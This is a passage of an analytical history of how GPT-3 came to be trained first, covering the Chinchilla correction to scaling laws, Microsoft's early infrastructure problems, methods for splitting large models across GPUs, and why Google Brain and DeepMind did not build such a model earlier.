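In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest error at each level of compute. In the second, they set nine levels of compute and tried models of many sizes at each. A model that was too small could not make good use of its text, and one that was too large saw too little of it, so the error formed a valley with the best size at the bottom. For the third method, they fitted a formula to all the final errors:

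error = E + A / (parameters)^α + B / (tokens)^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text.

All three methods led to nearly the same conclusion, that parameters and tokens should increase in about equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the even larger Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests.

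| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how sensitive the Chinchilla rule was to details of the analysis and found renewed reason to trust it.

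### Why the first measurements misled

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it gradually to zero over a fixed run of about 130 billion tokens, and had used the errors recorded along the way as results for shorter runs. This made short runs look worse than they were, because the adjustments are still large partway through a run, and the model's error is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there.

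This explanation became news in July 2026, when Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language models at OpenAI, wrote that the original scaling law was the product of a bug. A viral Chinese article about his post claimed that the industry had wasted a fortune on computing. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) checked the story against two replication studies from 2024 and found that the experiments had ruled out only one popular explanation, the learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues, who ran one of the replications, got Hoffmann and colleagues' result even with a learning rate that never fell.

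The replications point instead to several choices that distorted the results for small models. One was the warm-up, the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of 3,000 adjustments, which took about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than about 80 million parameters should have finished training by then, and many of the study's models were around that size or smaller. They needed extra text to make up for the slow start, so at low compute a very small model trained for a long time seemed best. The warm-up hardly affected larger runs, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really did.

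The way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters had a similar effect. They left out the table that converts tokens into numbers and the computation that turns the network's final numbers into a probability for each possible token. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network with six layers and a width of 512 has about 19 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in the table. In a network as wide as GPT-3, the table makes up less than half a percent of the total. Leaving it out therefore reduced the measured size of small models by a much larger fraction than that of large ones, which changed the slope of the trend line that OpenAI extended to GPT-3. Porian and colleagues also found that Kaplan and colleagues had not tuned their training settings separately for each model size.

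With these choices corrected, the original experimental setup gives almost exactly Hoffmann and colleagues' answer. Calling the choices "bugs" is imprecise, since Kaplan and colleagues openly left out the table because the trends looked cleaner without it. Almeida admits missing the problem too.

### What the mistake cost GPT-3

By Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, would have matched GPT-3's error with a third of its training compute. This probably overstates the saving, because the formula comes from their third method, which favoured smaller models than the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned the confidence intervals of that fit, and the original researchers later acknowledged a numerical mistake. The corrected version agrees better with the other methods. A rougher calculation,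 based on how slowly error rises as a model moves away from the best balance of parameters and tokens, suggests that GPT-3 used about twice the compute necessary. A fair estimate is that it used two to three times the compute necessary, probably closer to two.

For the same money, OpenAI could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its error would have been roughly 3 to 5 percent lower, which is the improvement Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for doubling or tripling the compute. That is small compared with the 24 percent reduction the formula predicted for the whole step up to GPT-3.

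A model with 51 billion parameters would also have been easier to build. Four V100s could have stored it, so engineers would have split each copy among fewer chips. The mistaken advice therefore made the project more dependent on people who could divide a very large network, and they were among the hardest to find. But the smaller model would have needed about twice as much text as the roughly 500 billion tokens OpenAI had prepared. The supply of text did not limit the GPT-3 that OpenAI trained, but it would have delayed this better-balanced model until OpenAI collected more or loosened its filter, which had removed nearly 99 percent of the raw web data.

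OpenAI had enough compute to find this out. Each model at the highest of Hoffmann and colleagues' nine compute levels took about 1 percent as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI did train seven smaller versions of GPT-3, but all of them used the same 300 billion tokens as the large one. Comparing them showed the benefit of a larger model, but not whether more text would have been a better use of the compute.

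A lack of knowledge limited GPT-3's quality in this respect, but it did not reduce the run's training compute. With that knowledge, OpenAI would have spent the same number of operations on a different model.

### Everything at once

OpenAI put together most of what GPT-3 needed in little more than a year. GPT-2, released in February 2019, suggested that a larger language model might be worth building. Microsoft agreed to invest in July and then built the cluster. The team used the scaling study to forecast how a larger model would perform, and also gained practice from it. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford, who co-wrote the study, had written its fast transformer code, and they later worked on GPT-3.

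These changes came so close together that it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered most. With the money alone, OpenAI would probably have trained a better game player. Its staff could have known from the forecast what to build, but without the cluster they would have had nowhere to train it. The share of computing that Amodei received is also hard to interpret, because it reflects both how strongly OpenAI's leaders believed in the project and how little computing the company had. At a company with Google's resources, a model of the same size would have taken only a small part of the total. A better test would be a firm that had some of these things for years but lacked others.

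## Microsoft: ample money, but too little infrastructure and too few specialists

Microsoft had ample money and rented out thousands of GPUs, but in 2018 it had no large language model of its own. On 12 June 2019, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates about how far the company had fallen behind Google. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest its first billion dollars in OpenAI. Scott's email and Nadella's reply, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), fill four pages of a court exhibit. Redactions cover the opening of the email, the end of the first page, most of the second, and all of the third and fourth, so the public can read only a few paragraphs of Scott's argument, without its conclusion.

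### Six months for a small model

Scott's main example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters that learns by filling in missing words and is useful for search. Even with Google's published design, Microsoft needed about six months to train a copy because "our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". Google had had the model for at least six months before that, so by Scott's count it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models.

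Scott also said that Microsoft had very smart people in its search, vision and speech groups, but that the core deep learning teams inside those groups were "very small" and "their ambitions have also been constrained". Even with more resources, those teams would first have to learn how to work at a larger scale. He said Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition".

A lack of money cannot explain the six months. That summer Microsoft published the recipe that its Bing search team had developed for training BERT-large, probably the same work that Scott had in mind. Once the recipe worked, a run took six days on 64 V100s, or 384 chip-days, compared with 148,000 chip-days for training GPT-3. At the hourly prices used in the various estimates for GPT-3, that run would have cost $12,000 to $31,000. Saurabh Tiwary, a manager on the Bing team, called it "non-trivial" to reach Google's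 quality on GPUs (Google had used its own TPUs). According to the announcement, distributed training was so complex and fragile that even experts could end up with an inferior model.

Nvidia's engineers were much better at training such models. *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), cites an Nvidia run that trained BERT-large in 67 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. That is about 48 chip-days, an eighth of what the Bing team used, though the two runs may not have processed the same amount of text.

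### Thousands of GPUs, but no training cluster

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman et al., 2019) examined 75 days of records from late 2017 for Philly, a service on one of Microsoft's clusters. The cluster had thousands of GPUs, far more than a copy of BERT-large needs. But 14 groups of users shared it, each with its own quota, and they ran about 96,000 jobs in that time.

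Servers in the same rack had 100-gigabit InfiniBand connections, but traffic between racks went over slower Ethernet. A large job therefore needed several servers in the same rack to be free at once, which rarely happened. When two thirds of the GPUs were busy, fewer than 4.5 percent of the servers were completely empty, and those were in different racks. This scattering caused 98 percent of the delays for jobs on more than eight GPUs, and group quotas caused the rest.

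After several failed attempts, the scheduler gave up on neighbouring servers and spread the job out. Jobs on 16 GPUs then ran less efficiently. On two servers, their chips were busy 44 percent of the time, and on eight servers only 29 percent. (A chip counts as busy here if any part of it is working, so its utilisation in the sense of operations against peak speed was lower still.)

Long runs also have to recover from failures, so they regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from which they can resume. On Philly, saving a checkpoint sometimes failed. Half of those failures came more than three hours into a job, and a tenth more than two and a half days in. Breakdowns in communication between servers made up about 1 percent of all failures but 15 percent of the GPU time lost to failures, because they typically happened about a day into a job.

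Jeon and colleagues describe a system designed for many modest jobs, which may have suited most of its users well. Their records predate BERT, and the Bing team ran its published recipe on Azure, so the study is only indirect evidence about the six months. But it shows how a company could own thousands of GPUs and still lack the hardware for a large run, because few of those GPUs could work together for a week.

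### Fitting 175 billion parameters into memory

BERT-large was small enough to fit on one GPU, so Microsoft could train it by giving every GPU its own copy. A model like GPT-3 has to be split up, and training it takes far more memory than the 350 gigabytes for its parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 16 bytes per parameter with the usual training method:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 175 billion parameters |
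| --- | --- | --- |
| Value, in 16-bit precision | 2 | 350 GB |
| Gradient, in 16-bit precision | 2 | 350 GB |
| Value, in 32-bit precision | 4 | 700 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 700 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 700 GB |
| Total | 16 | 2,800 GB |

The 32-bit copy is needed because many corrections are too small to register at 16 bits. The total would fill the memory of 88 V100s, at 32 gigabytes each. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, also keep a 32-bit copy of the gradient, which raises the total to 3,500 gigabytes, or 110 V100s.

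The network's intermediate results need memory too. Suppose the GPUs store only the numbers that pass from one layer to the next and recompute everything else during the backward pass, which adds about a third to the computation. The memory required is then

passages × layers × tokens per passage × width × 2 bytes

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so one passage of 2,048 tokens takes 4.8 gigabytes of memory. A full batch of 1,560 passages would take 7.5 terabytes, more than everything in the table. Engineers avoid this by processing a few passages at a time and adding up the gradients before they adjust the parameters.

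By early 2020 they had three main ways to divide the rest.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer. In *Megatron-LM*, Nvidia's researchers showed how to do this with few exchanges between GPUs. Part of a transformer layer multiplies its input X by a table of parameters A, applies a nonlinear function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by another table B. If A is cut into two sets of columns and B into two sets of rows, then

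f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each GPU can calculate one of the two terms alone, and the GPUs exchange results only once, to add the terms. Cutting A into rows instead would require an extra exchange before f, because f of a sum is not the sum of the f's. The part of the layer that compares tokens is easier to divide because it already consists of independent units called heads. In total, the GPUs exchange results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

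The GPUs have to wait for each exchange, so the method works well only over very fast links. Rajbhandari and colleagues give 300 gigabytes per second for a link inside an Nvidia server and 12.5 for a link between servers. If engineers split every layer of GPT-3 among 96 V100s, one attention head each, each GPU would exchange about 38 gigabytes per passage, according to the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. The exchange would take 0.13 seconds at the speed inside a server and 3 seconds at the speed between servers, while the arithmetic would take less than one second. When the ZeRO team split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, the GPUs ran at under 5 percent of their peak speed. The largest servers had 16 GPUs, which limited this method to models of roughly 16 to 20 billion parameters.

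**Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different servers, and passages move through them as on an assembly line. Only the output of the last layer on each server has to cross the network, about 50 megabytes per passage for GPT-3. The drawback is that the later servers have nothing to do when a batch starts, and the earlier ones have nothing to do in the forward pass once the last passage has gone by. The share of time the servers spend working is

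passages / (passages + stages − 1)

With 12 stages and 96 passages per copy of the model, the servers are busy 90 percent of the time. This setup matches a test of a GPT-3-sized model on 1,536 A100s, in which 16 copies shared a batch of 1,536 passages. With ten times as many GPUs and the same batch, each copy would get about ten passages, and the servers would be idle more than half the time. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers, but this required more communication.

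**ZeRO**, developed at Microsoft by Rajbhandari and colleagues, modifies ordinary data parallelism, in which every GPU stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. In the first stage, each GPU updates only a fraction of the parameters, so it can store the 32-bit values and running averages for that fraction alone. In the second stage, it also keeps only its share of the gradients. In the third, it also keeps only its share of the parameters and fetches the rest from other GPUs layer by layer as it needs them. The first two stages require no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, and the third requires 50% more.

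For a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, their formulas give these amounts of memory per GPU, before intermediate results:

| What the GPUs divide among themselves | ZeRO alone | ZeRO, with each layer split over 16 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary data parallelism) | 2,800 GB | 175 GB |
| 32-bit values and running averages | 702 GB | 46 GB |
| Gradients as well | 352 GB | 24 GB |
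| Parameters as well | 2.7 GB | 2.7 GB |

A V100 with 32 gigabytes could therefore manage with two stages of ZeRO and tensor parallelism inside each server, or with all three stages.

A model that fits into memory can still train slowly. Narayanan and colleagues compared all three stages of ZeRO with their own combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism on a GPT-3-sized model. On 384 A100s, training would have taken 90 days with ZeRO and 84 with their method. On 1,536, their method would have taken 23 days, but ZeRO would have taken 74, the same as on 768, because each GPU had less arithmetic to do for every parameter it fetched over the network. The team was testing a rival's software and did not combine ZeRO with tensor parallelism, as Microsoft did in practice. Even so, a laboratory with the wrong setup could have doubled its spending on chips without training any faster. Such software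 kept improving for years. *MegaScale* (2024) reports training a model of GPT-3's size up to 1.34 times as fast as Nvidia's Megatron-LM on the same number of GPUs.

### Turing-NLG and Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft caught up quickly. In February 2020, eight months after Scott's email, it announced Turing-NLG, then the largest published language model. It had 17 billion parameters, 50 times as many as BERT-large.

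Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* announcement gives 300,000 training steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. The total is 157 billion tokens and about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-3's training compute. Microsoft split each layer over four V100s with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software and used ZeRO for the rest of the parallelization. This combination required 256 GPUs instead of the 1,024 that Megatron-LM alone would have needed. Each GPU sustained 41.4 trillion operations per second, about a third of its peak, so the run should have taken two and a half weeks, or closer to three and a half if that speed includes recomputed operations. Even at the highest hourly price used for GPT-3, the computing would have cost less than $500,000.

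In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters. Training it required all the methods except the last stages of ZeRO. Each copy of the model occupied 280 A100s, with each layer split over the eight GPUs of a server and the 105 layers spread over 35 servers. Several copies trained in parallel. The run took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule.

Smith and colleagues report how long each step took on three sizes of cluster, which is enough to estimate the length of the run:

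| A100s | Copies of the model | Seconds per step | Days for 270 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 48 |
| 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 40 |
| 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 35 |

The actual run took somewhat longer because it began with smaller batches. The paper gives speeds of 113 to 126 trillion operations per second for each GPU, or up to 40 percent of peak, but these seem to include operations that the GPUs repeated to save memory. Excluding those repeated operations, utilisation was about 30 percent at best.

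Microsoft shared this work with Nvidia. The run used Nvidia's supercomputer Selene, and ten of the paper's 20 authors worked for Nvidia. One of them, Rewon Child, had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. The Microsoft authors included Tiwary, who had found BERT-large hard to train two years before. The team chose its learning rate by extrapolating from the values OpenAI had published for GPT-3 and its smaller versions. Two of the world's richest technology companies were still relying on a small pool of specialists and on OpenAI's experience.

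### Whether engineering or ambition held Microsoft back

Scott's email was part of an argument for a deal, and the case for paying an outside laboratory was stronger if Microsoft's own teams looked weak. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* interprets "this" as investing in OpenAI. *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Scott later testified that he had proposed the investment so that Microsoft could stay competitive.

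Scott may have overstated Google's lead in one respect. Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs* dates the use of large transformers in Bing to April 2019, two months before the email. That was about six months before Google publicly launched BERT in search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Bing is Now Utilizing BERT at a Larger Scale Than Google*. But Scott had already credited BERT-like models with a ten-percentage-point improvement in how well Google Search answered questions, so Google may have been using them before it announced them.

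Bing's success is consistent with the complaint about training. Its team could start from the finished model that Google had released and adapt it. It then served a much smaller version on more than 2,000 GPU virtual machines in four regions, each answering queries independently. Microsoft could therefore find many GPUs for a product that needed them, but machines in four regions cannot train one model together. When the Bing team published its recipe, it was advertising how easy training on Azure had become, which was the opposite of Scott's motive. It still described the work as difficult, which makes the six months believable.

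Scott began his explanation of the gap with ambition, which he wrote was driving everything "from datacenter design to compute silicon to networks" and software at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while these laboratories competed at games, and called that a mistake. By this account, Microsoft lacked the infrastructure because nobody there had set a goal that required it. Nadella seems to have drawn the same lesson, replying that the email also showed "why we will then ensure our infra folks execute".

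The speed of Microsoft's recovery supports this view. If its managers had decided in January 2019 to train something like GPT-3 that spring, they would have failed whatever they spent, because their engineers were still struggling with a model 1/500 the size. But staff and usable hardware were binding limits only over a few months, not over a year or more. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG within eight months of the email, and by May 2020 Rajbhandari and colleagues had run speed tests on models of up to 170 billion parameters, nearly GPT-3's size, using 400 V100s, though they did not train these models to completion. At the 15 petaflop/s they typically reached, training GPT-3 would have taken about eight months on those 400 GPUs, and Microsoft had just built a cluster of 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI.

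An earlier effort would have gone a little more slowly, because Turing-NLG depended on software that Nvidia released only in 2019. But Microsoft could have begun hiring engineers and connecting its GPUs properly a year or two sooner, and it didn't because it lacked the commitment. By 2020 it had that commitment, but it also had a sensible reason not to train its own GPT-3, since it was already paying OpenAI to do so.

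## Why Google Brain and DeepMind did not train a GPT-3 first

By 2019 Google had clusters built for training large models and engineers who knew how to use them, both of which Kevin Scott found missing at Microsoft. It also had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain, part of the company's research division, had helped invent the transformer. Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest engineers, had co-founded it and oversaw it. DeepMind, a London laboratory run by Demis Hassabis, had the same parent company but chose its own projects. Either laboratory could have trained a GPT-3 before OpenAI did, and they seem to have held back for partly different reasons.

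### What Google trained

Google trained its language models on TPUs, which it joined into clusters called pods. A third-generation pod had 1,024 chips. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published how many chips, days and operations it took to train four of these models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the training compute for two later models, LaMDA and PaLM.

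| Model | Date | Parameters | TPUs and time | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | Trained September 2019 | 11 billion | 512 for 20 days | 4.1 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Meena | Trained December 2019 | 2.6 billion | 1,024 for 30 days | 1.1 × 10^23 | 0.36 |
| GShard | Trained April 2020 | 619 billion, sparse | 1,024 for 3 days | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.04 |
| Switch Transformer | Trained October 2020 | 1.5 trillion, sparse | 1,024 for 27 days | 8.2 × 10^22 | 0.26 |
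| LaMDA | Announced 2021 | 137 billion | – | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| PaLM | Published 2022 | 540 billion | – | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |

T5 treats every language task as turning one text into another. Meena and LaMDA are chatbots, GShard is a translation model, and PaLM is a general-purpose model like GPT-3. The two sparse models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token.

Google used more compute than OpenAI to train its largest language models until GPT-3. Meena took about 110 times as much as GPT-2, assuming GPT-2 took 10^21 FLOP, and about 7,000 times as much as the larger version of the original transformer, which Google had published two and a half years earlier. The trend OpenAI reported in 2018 would have produced a 450-fold increase in that time. Starting from a run as small as the original transformer exaggerates Google's growth, but the increase was still fast enough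 to show that Google was not opposed to scale.

Google used 1.1 × 10^23 operations to train Meena, which had only 2.6 billion parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to process about 7 trillion tokens. Meena's training text was about 340 gigabytes, only 8.5 times as much as GPT-2's, so the model must have gone through it roughly a hundred times. With the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-3, the same compute would have trained a model of about 62 billion parameters, far larger than any dense language model that existed in December 2019.

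The same equipment could have trained a GPT-3. At the speed Google measured for Meena, one pod would have taken 84 days. The pod had about 35 terabytes of memory, and training GPT-3 takes 2.8 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. Splitting such a large network across chips reduces speed, but *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) puts the reduction at only 10 percent for DeepMind's Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3. Google's engineers also used their chips more efficiently than OpenAI's did. The four models with known chip counts ran at 28 to 39 percent of peak speed, compared with 20 percent for GPT-3, though smaller models are easier to run efficiently.

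Money was no obstacle either. The outside estimate for the whole T5 project is 10 million dollars, about what the whole GPT-3 project cost. Over several months, then, hardware, capital, and staff were not the binding limit at Google. The remaining explanations concern what its researchers and managers believed and how they allocated the chips.

### Shazeer's calculation

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had worked out the size of such a run in 2018. *Hot Chips Keynote* (Shazeer, 2025) includes his old slides, which show two articles about Abraham Lincoln written by transformers trained on Wikipedia. The model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as a "voodoo activist". The one with 5 billion wrote a fluent biography of a lawyer and president, with the right dates for the presidency, but said he was born in New Jersey and was the 19th president. Google had therefore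 trained a language model more than three times the size of GPT-2 before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

Shazeer then went through the usual reasons for keeping language models small. One was a fear that large models would merely memorise their text, which Shazeer answered by pointing to the trillions of words on the web. Another was memory. For that Shazeer and colleagues had written Mesh-TensorFlow, software that lets a programmer choose how to cut each table of numbers across a grid of chips. The last was speed:

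6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^11 tokens ÷ 1 week ≈ 10^17 operations per second

The 6 is the usual number of operations per parameter per token, and there are 10^11 parameters and 10^11 tokens. The result was a thousand times the speed Shazeer assumed for one TPU device rented from Google's cloud, and the next slide read "So build a supercomputer".

Such a machine would have trained GPT-3 in 36 days. Renting it at the price on Shazeer's slide, $1.35 per device-hour, would have cost about $1.2 million. The pod that trained Meena in 2019 reached a little under half the speed Shazeer wanted. Shazeer also assumed that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of the model's size. DeepMind's Chinchilla study confirmed that relation four years later, but with 20 tokens per parameter instead of Shazeer's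 one.

In 2018, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-3, at least one senior researcher at Google knew roughly what a GPT-3 would take. The arithmetic on the slides from that year is right, although the slides led up to one that read "I Told You So", and a speaker looking back naturally picks slides that aged well.

Shazeer apparently made the case again after Meena. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) describes an internal memo titled "MEENA Eats The World", which predicted that language models would become part of everyday life and take up most of the world's computing. According to the article, decision-makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it.

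Patel and Nishball give no source for this reaction. They also wrongly write that GPT-3 took more than 4,000 times as many operations to train as Meena, when the figures that Patterson and colleagues collected from Google and OpenAI give a factor of 2.8. They seem to have multiplied the ratio of the two models' parameters by the ratio of their texts, which leaves out how many times Google trained Meena on the same text. The memo probably existed, because its title is so specific. It is much less certain how managers received it or whether Shazeer used it to ask for a particular training run.

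### A market for chips

The best-known explanation of why Google did not act on such arguments comes from David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and then led Google's work on large language models for about a year before leaving in 2022 to found a start-up, Adept. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a podcast interview from March 2024, Luan recalled waking up stressed every day while OpenAI scaled up GPT-3. Google had the chips, the transformer's inventors and Shazeer, who was already giving talks about a model with a trillion parameters, so Luan assumed that Google would finish the same work first.

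At Google, Luan learned that Brain allocated chips through what employees called the Brain credit marketplace. Each researcher received a credit, and supply and demand determined how many chips it bought. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to "convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work". Luan thought Google's leaders should have given Shazeer half of the company's TPUs, and that if they had, "they would have destroyed us [OpenAI]".

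Shazeer confirmed how the system worked, but remembered it more fondly, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who wrote about the memo). Shazeer said that everyone at Brain had one credit and that people could pool their credits. Shazeer compared this to a universal basic income and thought it encouraged researchers to drop ideas that were not working. When a manager hands out the chips, every group has a reason to report that its project is going well. Google's later Gemini models were mostly directed centrally, which Shazeer credited with more collaboration and less duplicated work, but Shazeer wanted a mix of central direction and individual choice.

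One pod could have trained a GPT-3 in three months, so the job needed far less than half of Google's TPUs. If Luan's giant job meant a full pod, each credit covered about 50 chips, and about 20 people would have had to give up their chips for those three months. Researchers competed for chips mainly with each other, because Google trained its large models on separate supercomputers and did not have to take machines away from Search.

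Three of the teams in the table got a full pod between December 2019 and October 2020, and none of those runs lasted more than 30 days. We would expect this if researchers could persuade their colleagues to wait one month but not three. A simpler explanation for the 1,024-chip limit is that using more than one pod required another way of splitting the model. The credit market may also have worked differently in 2019. Luan joined Google only after GPT-3 existed, so Luan's account is direct evidence about 2021 but hearsay about earlier years.

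The effect of the credit market is also hard to separate from what the researchers believed. Twenty researchers, a small part of Brain, could get a pod for any project they valued more than their own work, so the lack of a larger run suggests that few of Shazeer's colleagues were convinced. They also had a career reason to refuse. Luan described Google's research culture as "you and your three best friends" writing a paper, while GPT-3's paper has 31 authors. A researcher who gave up three months of chips would have traded a paper of their own for a small share in someone else's. OpenAI avoided this problem because its leaders could give Dario Amodei half of the company's computing power.

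In February 2026, Latent Space asked Dean about Luan's explanation. Dean said he would "somewhat agree" with it, and recalled writing a one-page memo that called it stupid to fragment Google's resources. Brain, other parts of Google Research and DeepMind all had separate projects on language models or on models that combine text and images, which split up the company's best people as well as its chips. Dean proposed a single project, which became Gemini. But Dean's examples of DeepMind's separate work, Chinchilla and Flamingo, date from 2022. The memo therefore shows that Google's efforts were still fragmented two years after GPT-3, but it doesn't show whether Dean objected in 2019.

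Luan, Dean and Shazeer all had something at stake. Luan had spent much of the time at OpenAI pushing for a few large bets, and credits that policy for OpenAI's victory. Dean and Shazeer were leading Gemini when they gave their interviews, and Dean had overseen the laboratory whose rules they were discussing. (Dean was still at Google for the 2026 interview, which took place before the leadership change reported in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).) All three still agree about the mechanism, although Dean agrees only in part. Dean's partial agreement carries some weight because it means criticising Dean's own organisation.

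### Sparse models

Google did train the trillion-parameter model that Luan feared, Switch Transformer, five months after GPT-3, and Shazeer helped build it. But it was sparse. Some layers in a sparse model contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only one or a few of them. The extra experts let the model store more without adding much computation to each prediction. According to Patterson and colleagues, a token uses 0.25 percent of GShard's parameters and 0.1 percent of Switch Transformer's, which is about 1.5 billion in each case, as many as in all of GPT-2.

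Google's researchers saw sparse models as a more efficient way to get the same quality. Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, wrote in 2021 that sparse models could use less than a tenth of the energy of dense ones without losing accuracy. They calculated that GShard had needed about 1/45 as many processor-years as GPT-3, but the two models do different jobs, so this is weak evidence of how much computing a sparse GPT-3 would have needed. Google had good reason to care about efficiency, because it would have had to run its models for billions of users, and Nvidia estimated that running finished models makes up 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work.

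This preference helps explain why Google's published runs in 2020 were smaller than Meena. It does not explain the 2019 runs, since T5 and Meena were both dense, or why Google saved the compute instead of using it. A team that believed in scale could have used the same method to train a sparse model with as many operations as GPT-3. By the researchers' own argument, that model should have been much better than GPT-3.

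The method was sound. Dean told Patel that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much later Google model, also sends different tokens to different experts. But in 2020 Google used sparsity to reduce the cost of runs, while OpenAI was willing to spend more on them.

### Fear of releasing a chatbot

In a public conversation in December 2025, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company "for sure messed up" after publishing the transformer. He said Google did not take the invention seriously enough or necessarily "invest in scaling the compute", and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI "ran with it", he said, partly thanks to former Google employees such as Ilya Sutskever.

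Dean explained the fear more fully to Patel. Meena was available inside Google, and many employees chatted with it over lunch during the pandemic. But it could be offensive and often got facts wrong, and people who build a search engine want the right answer every time. Dean said Google had not appreciated how useful such a model could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as drafting a letter to a vet or summarising a text. When asked, in effect, whether Google had been too slow, he said it might have been nice to release a chatbot earlier but that the path Google took was "actually not a bad" one.

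Fear of embarrassment is a good explanation for why Google didn't release a chatbot to the public before ChatGPT, but a weaker one for why it didn't train a GPT-3 first, because a company can train a model without releasing it. Google did that with Meena, and DeepMind later kept Gopher private for a year. The fear affected training indirectly, since a model that can't go into a product earns nothing, which made it harder to justify using a TPU pod for three months.

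Dean's remark about letters and summaries points to a more basic problem. If Google's managers did not know what a large language model would be good for, they could not weigh the risk of releasing one against the benefit. When Patel asked whether Google regretted publishing the transformer, Shazeer similarly said that the company probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, and often saw it in what other companies were doing. By the definitions used so far, not seeing the opportunity is a lack of knowledge as much as a lack of commitment.

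Brin was criticising his own company, which makes the admission more believable. But it was easy to make by the end of 2025, when Google had caught up, and "underinvested" can mean several things. In the same conversation, he said that Google had invested heavily in computing for a long time. Both statements can be true if Google bought the chips but did not put enough of them into any one language model.

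### How good the case for scale looked in 2019

Some of Google's leaders had believed in larger networks for years. Dean told Patel about a network that Brain trained in the early 2010s on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores in 2,000 computers. It was about 50 times larger than any earlier network. Without any images labeled as cats, it developed a unit that responded to pictures of cats, and it later improved the best result on a large image-recognition test by 60 percent. Dean concluded that Brain should keep scaling up its networks.

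In 2019, even researchers who believed that bigger networks work better had little evidence that one enormous text predictor was worth three months on a TPU pod. Baidu's forecast for language was discouraging, and OpenAI had not yet published its scaling study. Nobody had seen a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt as well as GPT-3 later did. Even Gwern had doubts after T5 and Meena.

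Shazeer's Lincoln articles could have supported a case for or against training a larger model. As the models grew from 33 million to 5 billion parameters, their output improved from nonsense to an orderly biography, and someone who expected that to continue would have wanted a model with 100 billion. But the better article was still wrong about where Lincoln was born and which president he was, and it stated these errors in confident, readable prose. A manager responsible for a search engine could have seen it as a more dangerous product than the nonsense.

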